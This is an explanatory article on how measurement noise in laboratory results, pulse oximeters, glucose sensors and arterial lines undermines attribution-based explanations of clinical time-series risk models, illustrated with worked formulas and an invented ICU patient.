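# How reliable are explanations of clinical time-series models when the measurements are noisy?

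## What does an explanation of a clinical time-series model claim?

A clinical time-series model takes a patient's measurements in time order, such as laboratory results, blood pressures and heart rates, and computes an output from them. The output is usually a risk, such as the chance of kidney injury within the next day, but sometimes it is a recommended action, such as a dose. Many of these models are neural networks or large collections of decision trees whose arithmetic is too complex to follow by eye, so developers often show an explanation with the output, which is an account of why the model produced it.

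*Explainable artificial intelligence model to predict acute critical illness* (Lauritsen, Kristensen and colleagues, 2020) describes a typical example, an early-warning system built on 163,050 Danish hospital admissions. For one patient, the display shows a sepsis risk of 76.2% and plots over time the ten measurements that contributed most, with larger dots for readings that contributed more. High respiratory rate, high pulse and low albumin (a blood protein) are at the top of the list. A doctor can draw several different conclusions from such a chart, some better supported than others.

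### From the bedside to the screen

An invented patient on her second day in intensive care has her creatinine, mean arterial pressure and lactate measured. Creatinine is a waste product that the kidneys clear, so it rises in the blood when they fail. Mean arterial pressure is the average pressure driving blood through the organs. Lactate rises when tissues run short of oxygen, but also for other reasons. In *Machine learning for early prediction of circulatory failure*, Hyland, Faltys and colleagues (2019) present a system that every five minutes scores a patient's risk of circulatory failure in the next eight hours. They define circulatory failure as a lactate of at least 2 mmol/L together with either a mean arterial pressure of 65 mmHg or less or treatment with drugs that support the circulation.

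What appears on the screen depends on the state of the patient's body, which nobody observes directly. Clinical observations are partial measurements of that state (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026, *Medical world models*). An analyser or a pressure sensor measures part of it and reports a number, with some error.

Readings arrive at irregular times, but most models need a regular grid, so software then stores the readings on one. The pipeline of *HiRID-ICU-Benchmark* (2021), a public test suite for intensive-care models, keeps the last value in each five-minute step and carries it forward into empty steps. *A Domain Incremental Continual Learning Benchmark for ICU Time Series Model Transportability* (2026) uses hourly steps, fills gaps with the previous value or, if there is none, a normal value from a table, and adds a column that marks which cells are filled. *Improving Clinical Predictions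 through Unsupervised Time Series Representation Learning* (2018) carries a laboratory result forward for up to a day, so a carried value can be old. After that, the software substitutes the mean of the patient's earlier results. If the patient has no earlier results, it uses the population median.

If the laboratory reported the patient's lactate as 2.3 at 06:00 and the model runs at 10:00, the grid still has 2.3 at 10:00, although nobody has measured it since. The model turns the grid into a score. The explanation method, which is usually a separate calculation, has access to the model and the grid but not to anything that came before the grid.

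### Four kinds of explanation

**Shapley values** come from game theory, where they divide a joint payoff among players. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, adapted them to predictions under the name SHAP. The result is an attribution, an explanation that gives each input a number for its share in the output. Start from the model's average prediction, as if nothing were known about the patient. Reveal her readings one at a time and note how far the prediction moves at each step. The movement can depend on the order, so average over all orders:

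$$\phi_i=\sum_{S\subseteq F\setminus\{i\}}\frac{|S|!\,(|F|-|S|-1)!}{|F|!}\,\bigl[f_{S\cup\{i\}}(x)-f_S(x)\bigr]$$

Here $F$ is the set of all inputs, $S$ is a subset that excludes input $i$, and $f_S(x)$ is the expected output when only the inputs in $S$ are known. The fraction is the proportion of orderings of the inputs in which exactly the members of $S$ come before $i$. The shares add up to this patient's prediction minus the average prediction.

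For a linear model, $f(x)=\sum_j w_jx_j+b$, with inputs that are independent of one another, the sum collapses to

$$\phi_i=w_i\,(x_i-E[x_i])$$

that is, the weight times the input's distance from its average. (Lundberg and Lee print the intercept $b$ as the starting point in this case, but the shares then generally fail to add up. It has to be the average prediction.) Suppose a toy model gives the average patient 20 points and sounds an alarm above 30. All the numbers are invented:

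| Reading | Patient | Average | Weight | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Creatinine (µmol/L) | 140 | 100 | 0.1 | +4 |
| Mean arterial pressure (mmHg) | 66 | 78 | −0.5 | +6 |
| Lactate (mmol/L) | 2.3 | 1.5 | 10 | +8 |

Her score is 38, and lactate ranks first in the chart. The chart shows only that the lactate values in the grid raised this model's score by 8 points relative to the average patient.

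When readings move together, the share of a prediction credited to each one depends on how the calculation handles unknown readings. Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019), in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, consider a model that returns its first input and ignores the second, on data where the two are always equal. If the calculation uses the known input to infer the unknown one, the ignored input gets a nonzero share. If it averages over the unknown input without that inference, the ignored input gets zero, which they argue is the right answer. Clinical data contain many closely related pairs. For example, laboratories estimate kidney filtration rate from creatinine, so under the first method a model that reads only creatinine could appear to rely on the filtration rate.

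**Integrated gradients** are another attribution, designed for neural networks. The obvious way to find out whether an input matters is to nudge it and watch the output, which amounts to taking the gradient, or slope. This fails where the output has levelled off. If a risk score stops rising at a lactate of 6, the slope at 9 is zero, and lactate gets no credit for a score that it pushed to the ceiling. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, therefore add up the slopes along a straight line from a reference input $x'$, the baseline, to the actual input $x$:

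$$\mathrm{IG}_i(x)=(x_i-x'_i)\int_0^1\frac{\partial F(x'+\alpha(x-x'))}{\partial x_i}\,d\alpha$$

where $F$ is now the model. These shares also add up, this time to $F(x)-F(x')$. For images the baseline can be a black picture. A patient has no obvious counterpart, since a creatinine of zero doesn't occur in a living person. In the toy model, a baseline at the average patient reproduces the table exactly, while a healthy baseline with a lactate of 1.0 raises lactate's share from 8 to 13. Same model and same patient, but a different question.

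Integrated gradients and Shapley values can also disagree when they share a baseline. Sundararajan and colleagues give the example of a function that returns the smaller of two inputs, with a baseline of zero for both and actual values of 1 and 3. Integrated gradients assign all the credit to the first input, which determines the output, while Shapley values assign half to each. They call preferring one answer over the other "somewhat subjective", which seems right. They also argued that integrated gradients is the only method of its type that treats interchangeable inputs alike. Others later found counterexamples to the paper's uniqueness claims, and *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (Lundstrom and Razaviyayn, 2023) re-establishes uniqueness under other sets of conditions. Such proofs can show that a method follows from certain conditions,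 but they don't show whether a clinician's question meets those conditions.

**Attention weights** are numbers that some neural networks compute while making a prediction, to set how much each part of the input counts when the parts are combined. Displaying them takes no extra computation, and they look like a ranking of importance. As usually computed, though, they are positive and add up to one, so they cannot show whether a reading raised or lowered the risk. Jain and Wallace (2019), in *Attention is not Explanation*, found that very different weights could yield equivalent predictions in language models. Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, replied that whether attention counts as explanation depends on how explanation is defined, and that the substitute weights did poorly on a simple diagnostic test. On intensive-care records, the form of attention seems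 to matter a lot. *Temporal Island Sparse Autoencoders for Interpreting Clinical Time-Series Models* (2026) reports that raw weights did little better than random, whereas Fan, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *A Practical Guide Towards Interpreting Time-Series Deep Clinical Predictive Models*, rank attention combined with gradients among the best methods.

**Counterfactuals** assign no shares. A counterfactual is a changed input that would have produced a different output, and the usual aim is the smallest such change:

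$$\min_{x'}\ \mathrm{cost}(x,x')\quad\text{subject to}\quad f(x')\neq f(x)$$

with $f$ here standing for the decision, alarm or no alarm. In the toy model a lactate of 1.5 would have kept the alarm silent. So would a mean pressure of 82, or a creatinine of 60. Which change is smallest? Counted in raw units it is lactate, which moves by only 0.8. Counted in per cent it is blood pressure, at 24 against lactate's 35. *The Hidden Assumptions Behind Counterfactual Explanations and Principal Reasons* (2019) identifies this as a basic difficulty: the scales of different variables do not map onto one another, so somebody has to choose a distance.

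*Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* (2017), an early statement of the idea, holds that such statements can be made without knowing any causal relationship. This makes counterfactuals convenient, but poor advice on their own. In *Counterfactual Explanations for Time Series Should be Human-Centered and Temporally Coherent*, Chukwu, Schouten and colleagues (2025) distinguish explaining why one outcome occurred instead of another from recommending what to do, which requires much stronger assumptions. A doctor could raise the patient's pressure to 82 with a vasopressor, a drug that tightens the blood vessels, and the toy alarm would stop. But a patient with a lactate of 2.3 who is receiving that drug is in circulatory failure by the definition that Hyland and colleagues use.

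### Dividing credit over time

An explanation of a time-series prediction assigns a share of the prediction to every variable at every moment, whereas a table of three numbers needs only three shares. *Failure Modes of Time Series Interpretability Algorithms for Critical Care Applications* (Yadav and Subbian, 2025) uses 231 variables over seven days in five-minute steps, which makes 465,696 pairs of variable and time. Their model also makes a new prediction at each step, so many methods produce a new map of shares every five minutes. There is no agreed way to merge these maps into one account of how the patient deteriorated.

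Carried-forward values make the division of credit even odder. Between 06:00 and 10:00, the patient's single lactate result is repeated in 48 five-minute steps. A method that treats the steps as separate inputs may spread the credit over all of them or give most of it to the latest. If it favors the latest, the chart highlights a lactate value at 09:55, although nobody drew blood at that time.

When an explanation is plotted over time, readers can also mistake a change in the model's weighting for a change in the patient. Lauritsen and colleagues present a sepsis chart in which the dots for respiratory rate and pulse grow towards the moment of prediction, while the values themselves do not appear to rise. They interpret this as the model giving more weight to recent readings, but a hurried reader could easily think the patient is getting worse.

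A variable's name in an explanation can cover several inputs. Hyland and colleagues give their model the current lactate, summaries over various time spans, recurring shapes in the curve, a history of instability, and how intensively staff measured it. For INR, a clotting test, the measurement pattern contributes more than the current value. When INR appears in an explanation, it may therefore largely reflect that someone was worried enough to order the test.

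### One chart, three claims

One way to interpret the chart with lactate on top is that the model used the lactate reading of 2.3, so changing that value in the grid changes the score. This is a claim about a computation, and anyone with the model and the grid can check it without seeing the patient.

An explanation can also suggest that lactate would still rank first if a nurse drew another sample now. Suppose the second sample gives 1.8. Lactate's share falls from 8 points to 3, and the score from 38 to 33. The alarm still sounds, but blood pressure now ranks first and lactate last, even though the model is the same and the patient may not have changed. Whether a difference of 0.5 is within ordinary error depends on how much laboratory measurements and patients' lactate levels normally vary, which can't be determined by studying the model alone.

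A reader can also draw a third claim from the chart, that the lactate shows what is wrong with her. If the laboratory mixed up two tubes and the 2.3 belongs to the man in the next bed, the attribution is still correct, since the model did use that number, but it is worthless as a statement about her. Janzing and colleagues mark this distinction in their notation, with one symbol for the true feature of an object and another for the input that reaches the algorithm. They state that attribution concerns only the technical system and not causal relations "in the real world outside the computer".

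The mistake can also go the other way. Consider the toy model applied to a small, elderly patient whose creatinine is normally 50 and is now 100. This doubling is a serious sign for her kidneys, but the linear formula gives creatinine a share of exactly zero because 100 is the population average. The explanation is accurate about the model, which has no input for her usual level, but it leaves out the doubling, which is the most important fact about the patient.

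These claims are easy to confuse. Lauritsen and colleagues justify explanations partly by arguing that targeted treatment begins once the clinician understands which parameters caused a high score. But getting from the cause of a score to a target for treatment requires medical evidence that the attribution doesn't contain.

### Faithfulness, stability and consistency across retraining

Faithfulness is how well an explanation matches what the model used. Researchers commonly test it by deleting inputs. Fan and colleagues remove the inputs that an explanation ranks as relevant and record how far the predicted probability drops (comprehensiveness, where a large drop is good). They then do the same with the inputs it ranks as irrelevant (sufficiency, where a small drop is good). A known weakness of the test, which Sundararajan and colleagues raised for images, is that an input with parts removed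 may look unlike anything in the training data, and the output may drop for that reason alone.

Stability is how little an explanation changes when the input changes by an amount that does not matter clinically. Applying this definition requires medical judgment as well as mathematics, because someone has to decide which changes don't matter.

Consistency across retraining is the degree to which equally accurate models, retrained on the same data, give the same explanation. Across five splits of Hyland and colleagues' data, lactate's rank among the important variables had a standard deviation of 0.0, while the rank of INR, twelfth on the list, had a standard deviation of 34.6. This example fits the definition only roughly, because the data varied between runs and the ranking is global (about the model as a whole), whereas a bedside explanation is local (about one prediction). Still, a doctor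 who saw INR in an explanation would have reason to wonder whether a retrained model would also include it. Lundberg and Lee use "consistency" differently, for a mathematical rule that if a model changes so that an input contributes more, the share credited to that input must not fall.

None of these properties is enough alone. Software that printed "lactate 50%, blood pressure 30%, creatinine 20%" beside every patient's score would be perfectly stable when the readings changed and perfectly consistent when the model was retrained. It would also be useless, because its output wouldn't depend on the readings or the model. A deletion test should expose the problem in patients whose score depends on creatinine, but if lactate dominates in most patients, the fixed list could still do fairly well on average.

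High faithfulness also causes problems. If a model's score jumps when lactate crosses 2.0, a faithful explanation has to jump too, because a smoother one would misdescribe the model. If one model relies on creatinine and an equally accurate one relies on the filtration rate computed from it, their explanations can differ even though each is entirely faithful to its own model. Whether the doctor sees creatinine or filtration rate then depends on the training run rather than the patient.

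## How much of a change in a patient's readings is measurement noise?

In the invented example, the patient's lactate was 2.3 mmol/L in the first sample and 1.8 in the second, a change large enough to move blood pressure to the top of the chart. The patient may have improved, or her condition may not have changed at all, since two samples from an unchanged patient rarely give exactly the same number. The difference can come from the tube, the analyser, normal fluctuation in her body, or an inaccurate record of when the nurse drew the blood.

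Some of these errors are random. They make some results too high and others too low, so averaging many results mostly cancels them. Others are biases, which push every result in the same direction, so averaging does not reduce them.

### From the vein to the database

A difficult blood draw or rough transport to the laboratory can burst red blood cells, which is known as haemolysis. Red cells contain far more potassium than the fluid around them, so a haemolysed sample can show high potassium in a patient whose potassium is normal. Haemolysis always raises the potassium reading, though by a different amount in each tube, so neither averaging several haemolysed samples nor retesting the same tube removes the error. Blood cells also keep turning glucose into lactate after the draw, so a long wait before analysis can raise the measured lactate and lower the measured glucose.

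Errors of this kind are seldom quantified. Ćelap, Vukasović and colleagues (2017) say that nobody can quantify the uncertainty that arises before analysis, so they estimate only what the analysis itself adds. Their paper, *Minimum requirements for the estimation of measurement uncertainty*, gives recommendations for Croatian laboratories.

Measurement noise in a laboratory result is called analytical variation, the spread of results when the same sample goes through the analyser repeatedly. Laboratories express it as a coefficient of variation, the standard deviation as a percentage of the mean, and calculate it from their quality-control samples. Ćelap and colleagues advise collecting about six months of these results and doubling the coefficient to get a range with roughly 95% confidence. With a coefficient of 2.5%, the range for a creatinine reading of 88 µmol/L is about 84 to 92. Laboratories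 don't usually print this range on the report, so a model is likely to receive only the 88.

Measurement noise also depends on the laboratory method. Laboratories measure creatinine with either enzymatic methods or the Jaffe method, a colour reaction with alkaline picrate that other substances in the blood can also trigger. *Routine serum creatinine measurements* (2015) compared 26 analysers, and the five that missed the minimum standard for repeatability at the lowest concentration all used Jaffe-type methods.

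Most analytical variation is random, but some is not. An analyser uses a calibrator, a material of known concentration, to convert its signal into a concentration. Ćelap and colleagues point out that different lots of the same calibrator can deviate noticeably from one another, and every result run on one lot shares that lot's error. Over several years this error looks random because the lots deviate in both directions, but over one patient's four-day stay it is a bias.

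Within-subject biological variation is the natural fluctuation of a quantity around one person's usual level. To separate it from analytical variation, Carobene, Marino and colleagues (2017), in *The EuBIVAS Project*, froze each participant's samples and later ran them in duplicate in a single session. Duplicates of one sample can differ only because of the analysis, so any further difference between a person's samples is biological. The within-subject variation for creatinine was 4.4% with an enzymatic method and 4.7% with alkaline picrate, compared with the 5.9% then available online. The *Meta Analysis for Creatinine* in the European database of biological variation (biologicalvariation.eu) now lists medians from 4.1% to 4.5%, most of them 4.4%. The body regulates some other substances more tightly. The database lists 1.0% for chloride (*Meta Analysis for Chloride*) and 1.8% for calcium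 (*Meta Analysis for Calcium (Ca)*), so a percentage change that would be unremarkable in creatinine can be a clear signal in chloride.

This variation is random around the person's usual level, and averaging over enough days removes most of it, but a single reading can still mislead. In *Predicting hypertension control using machine learning*, Mroz, Griffin and colleagues (2024) plot the readings of a typical patient whose blood pressure repeatedly crosses the line between controlled and uncontrolled hypertension within short periods. They think any model is unlikely to predict all of these crossings.

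Two laboratories can each be precise and still disagree. *Assessing laboratory performance for markers of kidney injury/function* (2026) covers 4,927 laboratories, most of them in Brazil, that took part in external quality checks. For creatinine, the typical spread within groups of laboratories using the best methods was 3.3% to 3.4%, and spreads have been falling over time. Differences between methods can also depend on the creatinine level. In *Impact of creatinine measurement methods on eGFR and GFR category assignment* (2026), the Jaffe and enzymatic methods differed by 1.7% on average, but the difference on the fitted line was less than 1% at 88 µmol/L and about 2% at 440 µmol/L.

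For any one patient, a difference between measurement methods is a bias, and if the hospital changes method between two samples, that bias looks like a change in the patient. *Quality Control Measures over 30 Years in a Multicenter Clinical Study* describes how a long-running diabetes study handled this carefully. When the laboratory changed its creatinine method, researchers compared results on current and old stored samples, then recalculated the historic values. Few hospitals have decades of frozen serum to do this with. Mroz and colleagues found that the average creatinine in their records rose by more than 6% over seven years, which they take as a sign of declining health among the patients. They may be right, but a new method or a different calibrator can also change an average, and the average alone isn't enough to identify the cause.

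In *There is no such thing as a validated prediction model*, Van Calster, Steyerberg and colleagues (2023) expect a model's performance to vary between hospitals, partly because of such differences. They add that predictions can get worse when measurements are of higher quality than those in the development data. A model fitted to noisy readings tends to give them little weight, which is too little once the readings improve.

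A measurement can be accurate but have the wrong time attached. A database may record the time of the order, the blood draw, the sample's arrival or the result. If a patient's lactate is rising by 0.5 mmol/L an hour and the result's time stamp is 90 minutes after the draw, the recorded value is 0.75 mmol/L too low for that time. If her lactate is falling at the same rate, the value is 0.75 mmol/L too high, and if it's steady there is no error. Results always arrive after the draw, so these delays don't average out to zero.

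### How large a difference counts

The reference change value combines analytical and within-subject variation into the smallest difference between two results that they are unlikely to produce without any real change. Call the two coefficients of variation $CV_A$ and $CV_I$. If the two sources are independent, their squares add, so a single result has a spread of $\sqrt{CV_A^2+CV_I^2}$. A difference between two results contains the errors of both, which multiplies the spread by $\sqrt2$. With bell-shaped errors, 95% of the differences in an unchanged patient lie within 1.96 times that spread:

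$$\mathrm{RCV}=\sqrt2\times1.96\times\sqrt{CV_A^2+CV_I^2}$$

The European database lists a within-subject variation of 4.4% for creatinine. The analytical variation should come from the laboratory that ran the test. *Moving percentage of failed delta checks* (2026), which applies the formula to laboratory quality control, reports 2.5% for one laboratory's analyser. With these two values, the formula gives a threshold of 14.0%. A rise from 88 to 98 µmol/L is 11.4%, so it may not be a real change. The second result would have to reach about 100 µmol/L to pass the threshold.

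The answer moves with the inputs:

| Inputs for creatinine | Analytical | Within-subject | Reference change value | From 88, the second result must reach |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Enzymatic method, Carobene and colleagues | 1.1% | 4.4% | 12.6% | 99 |
| One laboratory's analyser, database value | 2.5% | 4.4% | 14.0% | 100 |
| Alkaline picrate, Carobene and colleagues | 4.4% | 4.7% | 17.8% | 104 |
| One laboratory's analyser, older online value | 2.5% | 5.9% | 17.8% | 104 |

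The threshold for a real change also depends on the choice of 95% confidence. *Moving percentage of failed delta checks* uses 99%, which raises the multiplier from 1.96 to 2.58, and with a within-subject variation of 4.7% it calculates a threshold of 19%.

The threshold does not cleanly separate real changes from noise. With the 14.0% figure, noise alone would produce a rise of 11.4% or more in about one in 18 pairs of results. If the patient's creatinine had truly risen by 10 µmol/L, the second result would pass the threshold only about one time in three. A result of 98 is therefore some evidence of a change, though weak.

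Measuring more quantities also makes a false alarm more likely. If a laboratory measures 20 unrelated quantities twice in a completely stable patient, there is a 64% chance that at least one will change by more than its 95% threshold. A doctor or program that looks for the reading that changed most will therefore often find one that changed by chance.

Whether a change could be noise also depends on the patient's usual level. A common criterion for acute kidney injury is a creatinine rise of at least 26.5 µmol/L within 48 hours. For someone who starts at 88 µmol/L, that is a 30% rise, well above the noise. For someone with chronic kidney disease who starts at 190 µmol/L, it is just under 14%, so noise could occasionally produce the rise that a kidney model is built to predict.

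The formula can also be used to find how large the spread must be for a given change to lie within the noise. The fall in lactate from 2.3 to 1.8 is about 22%, which lies within the noise if the combined spread of a single lactate result is 8% or more. A spread that large seems quite likely, because lactate can rise within minutes after a seizure or a struggle.

### What acute illness does to the formula

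The calculation holds only when a patient's results vary around one fixed level, which is often not the case in intensive care. After a kidney injury, creatinine can climb for days before it settles, and a large infusion can dilute it in the meantime. Suppose four daily creatinine results are 88, 93, 98 and 103. Each is less than 6% above the last, so comparing each result only with the previous one would flag none of them. But the total rise is 17%, and three rises in a row would worry most doctors.

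A second problem is that the within-subject figure is itself uncertain. *Critical appraisal and meta-analysis of biological variation estimates for kidney related analytes* found 61 papers on the subject, of which three earned the top grade for quality and 48 earned a C. It also reports that estimates for some substances may depend on age or state of health. *Biological variation and reference change value of the estimated glomerular filtration rate* (2022), a review of the kidney filtration rate that laboratories compute from creatinine, notes that its data come from idealised, standardised conditions and that little is known about how biological variation changes as filtration falls. If illness doubled the within-subject variation of creatinine to 8.8%, the threshold would rise from 14% to 25%.

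The 14% threshold also requires the errors in the two results to be independent. If the results share errors, the threshold is too high rather than too low, because errors common to both cancel when one result is subtracted from the other. Two samples taken an hour apart may share a calibrator lot, a recent infusion and the same phase of the patient's daily rhythm. If half of the error variance were common, the threshold would fall to about 10%, and the rise from 88 to 98 would exceed it. In a very sick patient, then, 14% could be too high or too low, and nobody can tell which from the two results alone.

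### Pulse oximeters and skin colour

Most readings in an intensive-care database come from sensors rather than laboratory tests. A pulse oximeter, for example, shines two wavelengths of light through a fingertip and uses their absorption to estimate how much of the haemoglobin in the arteries carries oxygen. Melanin, the pigment in skin, also absorbs light.

In *The impact of skin tone on performance of pulse oximeters*, Martin, Doidge and colleagues (2026) tested five fingertip models that England's health service had supplied for home use during the covid-19 pandemic. They compared 11,018 readings from 903 intensive-care patients with laboratory values from arterial blood drawn immediately afterwards. They measured skin tone with a spectrophotometer, whereas many earlier studies relied on ethnicity or a colour chart. At the same true oxygen saturation, readings were on average 0.6 to 1.5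 percentage points higher in patients with dark skin than in those with light skin.

This had a large effect on missed cases, even though it sounds negligible. When true saturation was 92% or less, the share of readings above 94% ranged from 1.2% to 26.9% in light skin and from 7.6% to 62.2% in dark skin across the five models. False alarms, however, were less common in dark skin.

A hypothetical device shows how a small bias can change the share of readings above a threshold. Suppose that at a true saturation of 92%, its readings average 93 in light skin and 94 in dark skin, with a standard deviation of 2 points in both. Then 31% of readings in light skin would be above 94, compared with 50% in dark skin. Averaging more readings makes matters worse in one respect for the patient with dark skin, because the average settles on 94 and the margin of error narrows around that wrong number.

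The standard measure of accuracy, root mean square error, combines bias with random scatter, so it barely reflects bias by skin tone. For the invented device, it is 2.2 points in light skin and 2.8 in dark skin. Both would be within the international standard's limit, which Philips (2026), a manufacturer, gives as 3%. Martin and colleagues found the same insensitivity in their data, where random error dominated the measure. They also note that the current standard requires observations from only ten people and has no requirements for skin tone.

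Martin and colleagues tested home devices rather than hospital monitors, and critically ill patients often have poor blood flow in the fingers, which can worsen the bias. The wider evidence is mixed, partly because of who took part in the studies. *Effect of skin tone on the accuracy of the estimation* (2024), a systematic review, included 18 prospective clinical studies. Nine reported no inaccuracy related to skin tone, but the largest of those nine had only one participant with dark skin among 400. By contrast, *The Silent Saboteur*, a teaching case, cites a study in the *New England Journal of Medicine* that found hidden low oxygen in 11.7% of Black patients and 3.6% of white patients whose oximeters showed 92% to 96%.

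All five devices that Martin and colleagues tested read too high at low saturations and too low at high ones, so they understate a fall in saturation in any patient. A model therefore cannot avoid the error by looking only at changes in the reading, as it could if the error were a fixed offset. Dark skin may add to this understatement, since *Characterizing the influence of skin pigmentation on pulse oximetry* (2025) reports that, in live pigs, pigment weakened the device's response to changes in saturation. Martin and colleagues still advise giving trends more weight than single readings, particularly in patients with darker skin.

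A trend in oximeter readings is still better than a single reading, but sleep studies also suggest that its size may be wrong. HealthDay's *Pulse Oximetry-Based Scoring May Miss Sleep Apnea Events in Black Patients* (2026) describes two cohorts in which the share of breathing disturbances that registered as a fall of at least 4% in oxygen saturation was 20% to 21% lower in Black than in white participants. There was no such gap when events were scored by changes in heart rate, which makes a fault in the oximeter more plausible than a difference in the disturbances.

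In January 2025, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) proposed testing pulse oximeters on at least 150 people with a range of skin tones, but its new recommendations, *Pulse Oximeters for Medical Purposes* (2025), are still a non-binding draft. Martin and colleagues object that the draft would still allow a 1.5-point difference in bias between light and dark skin, about the largest difference they observed. Taylor (2026), in *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year*, reports that the final version is among the agency's second-tier priorities for fiscal 2027, to be published if resources permit.

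Better devices may come sooner. Philips states that its newly cleared sensor varies by less than 0.5% between light and dark skin, but this figure comes from the company's summary of its own tests. Poor circulation, skin thickness, skin temperature, tobacco use and nail polish can also affect readings, according to FDA's information page *Pulse Oximeters*.

### Glucose sensors and pressure lines

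A continuous glucose monitor reads glucose through a thin sensor under the skin, in the fluid between the cells. Glucose takes some minutes to pass from the blood into that fluid, and smoothing by the device's software can add to the delay. If $g(t)$ is the blood glucose and $\tau$ the total lag, the display shows roughly

$$g(t-\tau)\approx g(t)-\tau\,\frac{dg}{dt}$$

so the error depends on how fast glucose is changing. Assume a lag of ten minutes and a fall of 0.1 mmol/L per minute. The display then shows 4.6 when the blood is at 3.6, already below the 3.9 at which doctors usually speak of low glucose. During a rise the display is too low instead. Over a whole day the two errors roughly cancel, and the daily average can be nearly right even though every reading during the fall, when a warning matters most, was too high.

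Glucose sensors have ordinary measurement error as well as lag. Manufacturers usually summarise accuracy as the mean absolute relative difference, the average size of the gap between sensor and reference as a percentage of the reference. If this figure is 9%, the average gap at a glucose of 6 mmol/L is about 0.5 mmol/L. But the figure ignores the sign of the gap, so a sensor that always reads 9% high can have the same score as one whose readings scatter around the true value. Averaging readings reduces the error only for the sensor whose readings scatter.

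An arterial pressure line is a catheter in an artery, connected by fluid-filled tubing to a pressure sensor. The fluid can oscillate, and its damping determines how well the sensor follows each heartbeat. An air bubble, a clot or a kink adds damping and flattens the wave, so the systolic pressure (the peak) reads too low and the diastolic pressure (the trough) too high. With too little damping, the wave overshoots, so the systolic pressure reads too high and the diastolic too low. The mean pressure changes much less, so it is a more reliable input for a model.

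The mean is also wrong when the sensor is at the wrong height. If the sensor sits 10 cm below the heart, the weight of the fluid adds about 7 mmHg to every pressure. A patient with a true mean of 62 mmHg, below the limit of 65 in Hyland and colleagues' definition of circulatory failure, would then have a reading of 69. Movement and routine care cause briefer errors. The trace can jump or go flat for several seconds when the patient bends a wrist, or when a nurse flushes the line or draws blood from it. Taking a median over several minutes removes most of these brief errors but doesn't correct for a badly placed sensor.

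### Why many readings can be worth little more than one

Monitors produce so many readings that noise might seem to matter less for them than for laboratory results. With independent errors, the average of $n$ readings has a standard error of $\sigma/\sqrt n$, where $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of one reading's error, and a hundred readings cut the noise to a tenth. But readings taken close together share a catheter, a patch of skin, a posture and often a smoothing filter, so when one is too high, the next probably is as well. If every pair of errors has correlation $\rho$, then $n$ readings are worth only

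$$n_{\mathrm{eff}}=\frac{n}{1+(n-1)\rho}$$

independent ones. With a correlation of 0.8, the twelve five-minute readings in an hour are worth 1.2 readings, and even an unlimited number would be worth only 1.25. The lactate result that software carried forward into 48 five-minute steps is the extreme case. Its copies have a correlation of 1, so together they are worth exactly one measurement.

The correlation between errors usually fades as readings get further apart in time, so the length of the recording matters more than the number of readings. Suppose the errors of neighbouring five-minute readings have a correlation of 0.9, and that this falls by the same factor with each further step. A day's 288 readings then estimate an average about as precisely as 15 independent readings would. A monitor that stored a value every minute would produce 1,440 readings a day, but these would still be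 equivalent to about 15 independent ones.

Shared errors are also hard to spot, because they cancel in the differences between neighbouring readings. If the errors in neighbouring readings have a correlation of 0.9, the noise in the change from one reading to the next is less than a third of what independent errors would cause, so the trace looks smooth and trustworthy. If the pressure sensor has slipped 10 cm down the side of the bed, the next hour's twelve readings will agree closely but will all be about 7 mmHg too high.

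## How does measurement noise change an explanation?

An error in one lactate result changes one patient's explanation until the next result arrives. Errors in the thousands of training readings change the model itself, and therefore every explanation of its outputs. Bedside noise makes explanations vary, which anyone can see by repeating the measurement. Repeating a measurement doesn't reveal the effect of training noise, which tends to make explanations more stable while attributing outputs to the wrong readings.

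### Noise in the reading being explained

In a linear model, a reading's share of the score is its weight times its distance from the average. If the recorded value contains an error $\varepsilon_i$, the chart shows

$$\hat\phi_i=w_i\,(x_i+\varepsilon_i-E[x_i])=\phi_i+w_i\,\varepsilon_i$$

so the noise in the attribution is the weight times the noise in the reading. If the reading's error has standard deviation $\sigma_i$, the share's error has standard deviation $|w_i|\,\sigma_i$. A sloppy measurement with a tiny weight does little harm, while a precise one with a large weight can swing the chart.

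Suppose two readings truly contribute 0.50 and 0.40 to a score, and independent noise gives each contribution a standard deviation of 0.10. The true gap between them is 0.10, and the standard deviation of the measured gap is $\sqrt{0.10^2+0.10^2}=0.14$. If the noise is normally distributed, the two readings are ranked in the wrong order about 24% of the time. Two sets of measurements from the same unchanged patient would disagree about the order 36% of the time. Averaging four independent measurements of each reading reduces the 24% to 8%. Errors are more common when more readings have similar contributions. If four readings contribute 0.40 each instead of one, then without averaging, the reading that contributes 0.50 ranks first only about half the time.

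The toy model from the first section can show how this compares with noise in the alarm. Assume that the patient's true values are the ones in the grid, that a single creatinine result has a combined analytical and biological spread of 5%, that lactate has one of 8%, and that the pressure reading has an error of 4 mmHg:

| Reading | True share | Noise in the reading | Weight | Noise in the share |
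|---|---|---|---|---|
| Creatinine | +4 | 7 µmol/L | 0.1 | 0.7 |
| Mean arterial pressure | +6 | 4 mmHg | −0.5 | 2.0 |
| Lactate | +8 | 0.18 mmol/L | 10 | 1.8 |

The total score has a noise of about 2.8 points. Because the score is 38 and the alarm threshold is 30, a repeat measurement would turn off the alarm only about 0.2% of the time. But lactate would no longer rank first in roughly a quarter of repeats, and blood pressure would nearly always replace it. A hospital that tested the alarm by repeating measurements could therefore find it almost perfectly reproducible without learning whether the reason shown beside it is also reproducible.

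The reasoning behind the reference change value also applies to shares. Lactate's share has to change by about 5.1 points between two charts before noise becomes an unlikely cause. In the invented example, it fell from 8 to 3 when the second sample measured 1.8. Noise could therefore just account for the 5-point drop that moved blood pressure to the top.

### Trends are noisier than levels

Many clinical models use the direction in which a reading is moving, since a falling blood pressure is worse news than a low but steady one. Slopes amplify noise. Take hourly pressure readings with independent errors of 4 mmHg. The slope from two of them is their difference divided by one hour, and its standard deviation is $4\sqrt2=5.7$ mmHg per hour. For a straight line fitted through readings at times $t_1,\dots,t_n$, the general formula is

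$$\mathrm{SD}(\text{slope})=\frac{\sigma}{\sqrt{\sum_i (t_i-\bar t)^2}}$$

With six hourly readings the sum under the root is 17.5, and the standard deviation drops to about 1.0.

If the patient's true pressure is falling by 3 mmHg per hour, the two-reading slope has the wrong sign about 30% of the time, and the chart then lists a rising pressure as a reassuring factor. A six-reading slope almost never has the wrong sign, but because it covers five hours, it is slow to reflect a collapse that began 40 minutes ago.

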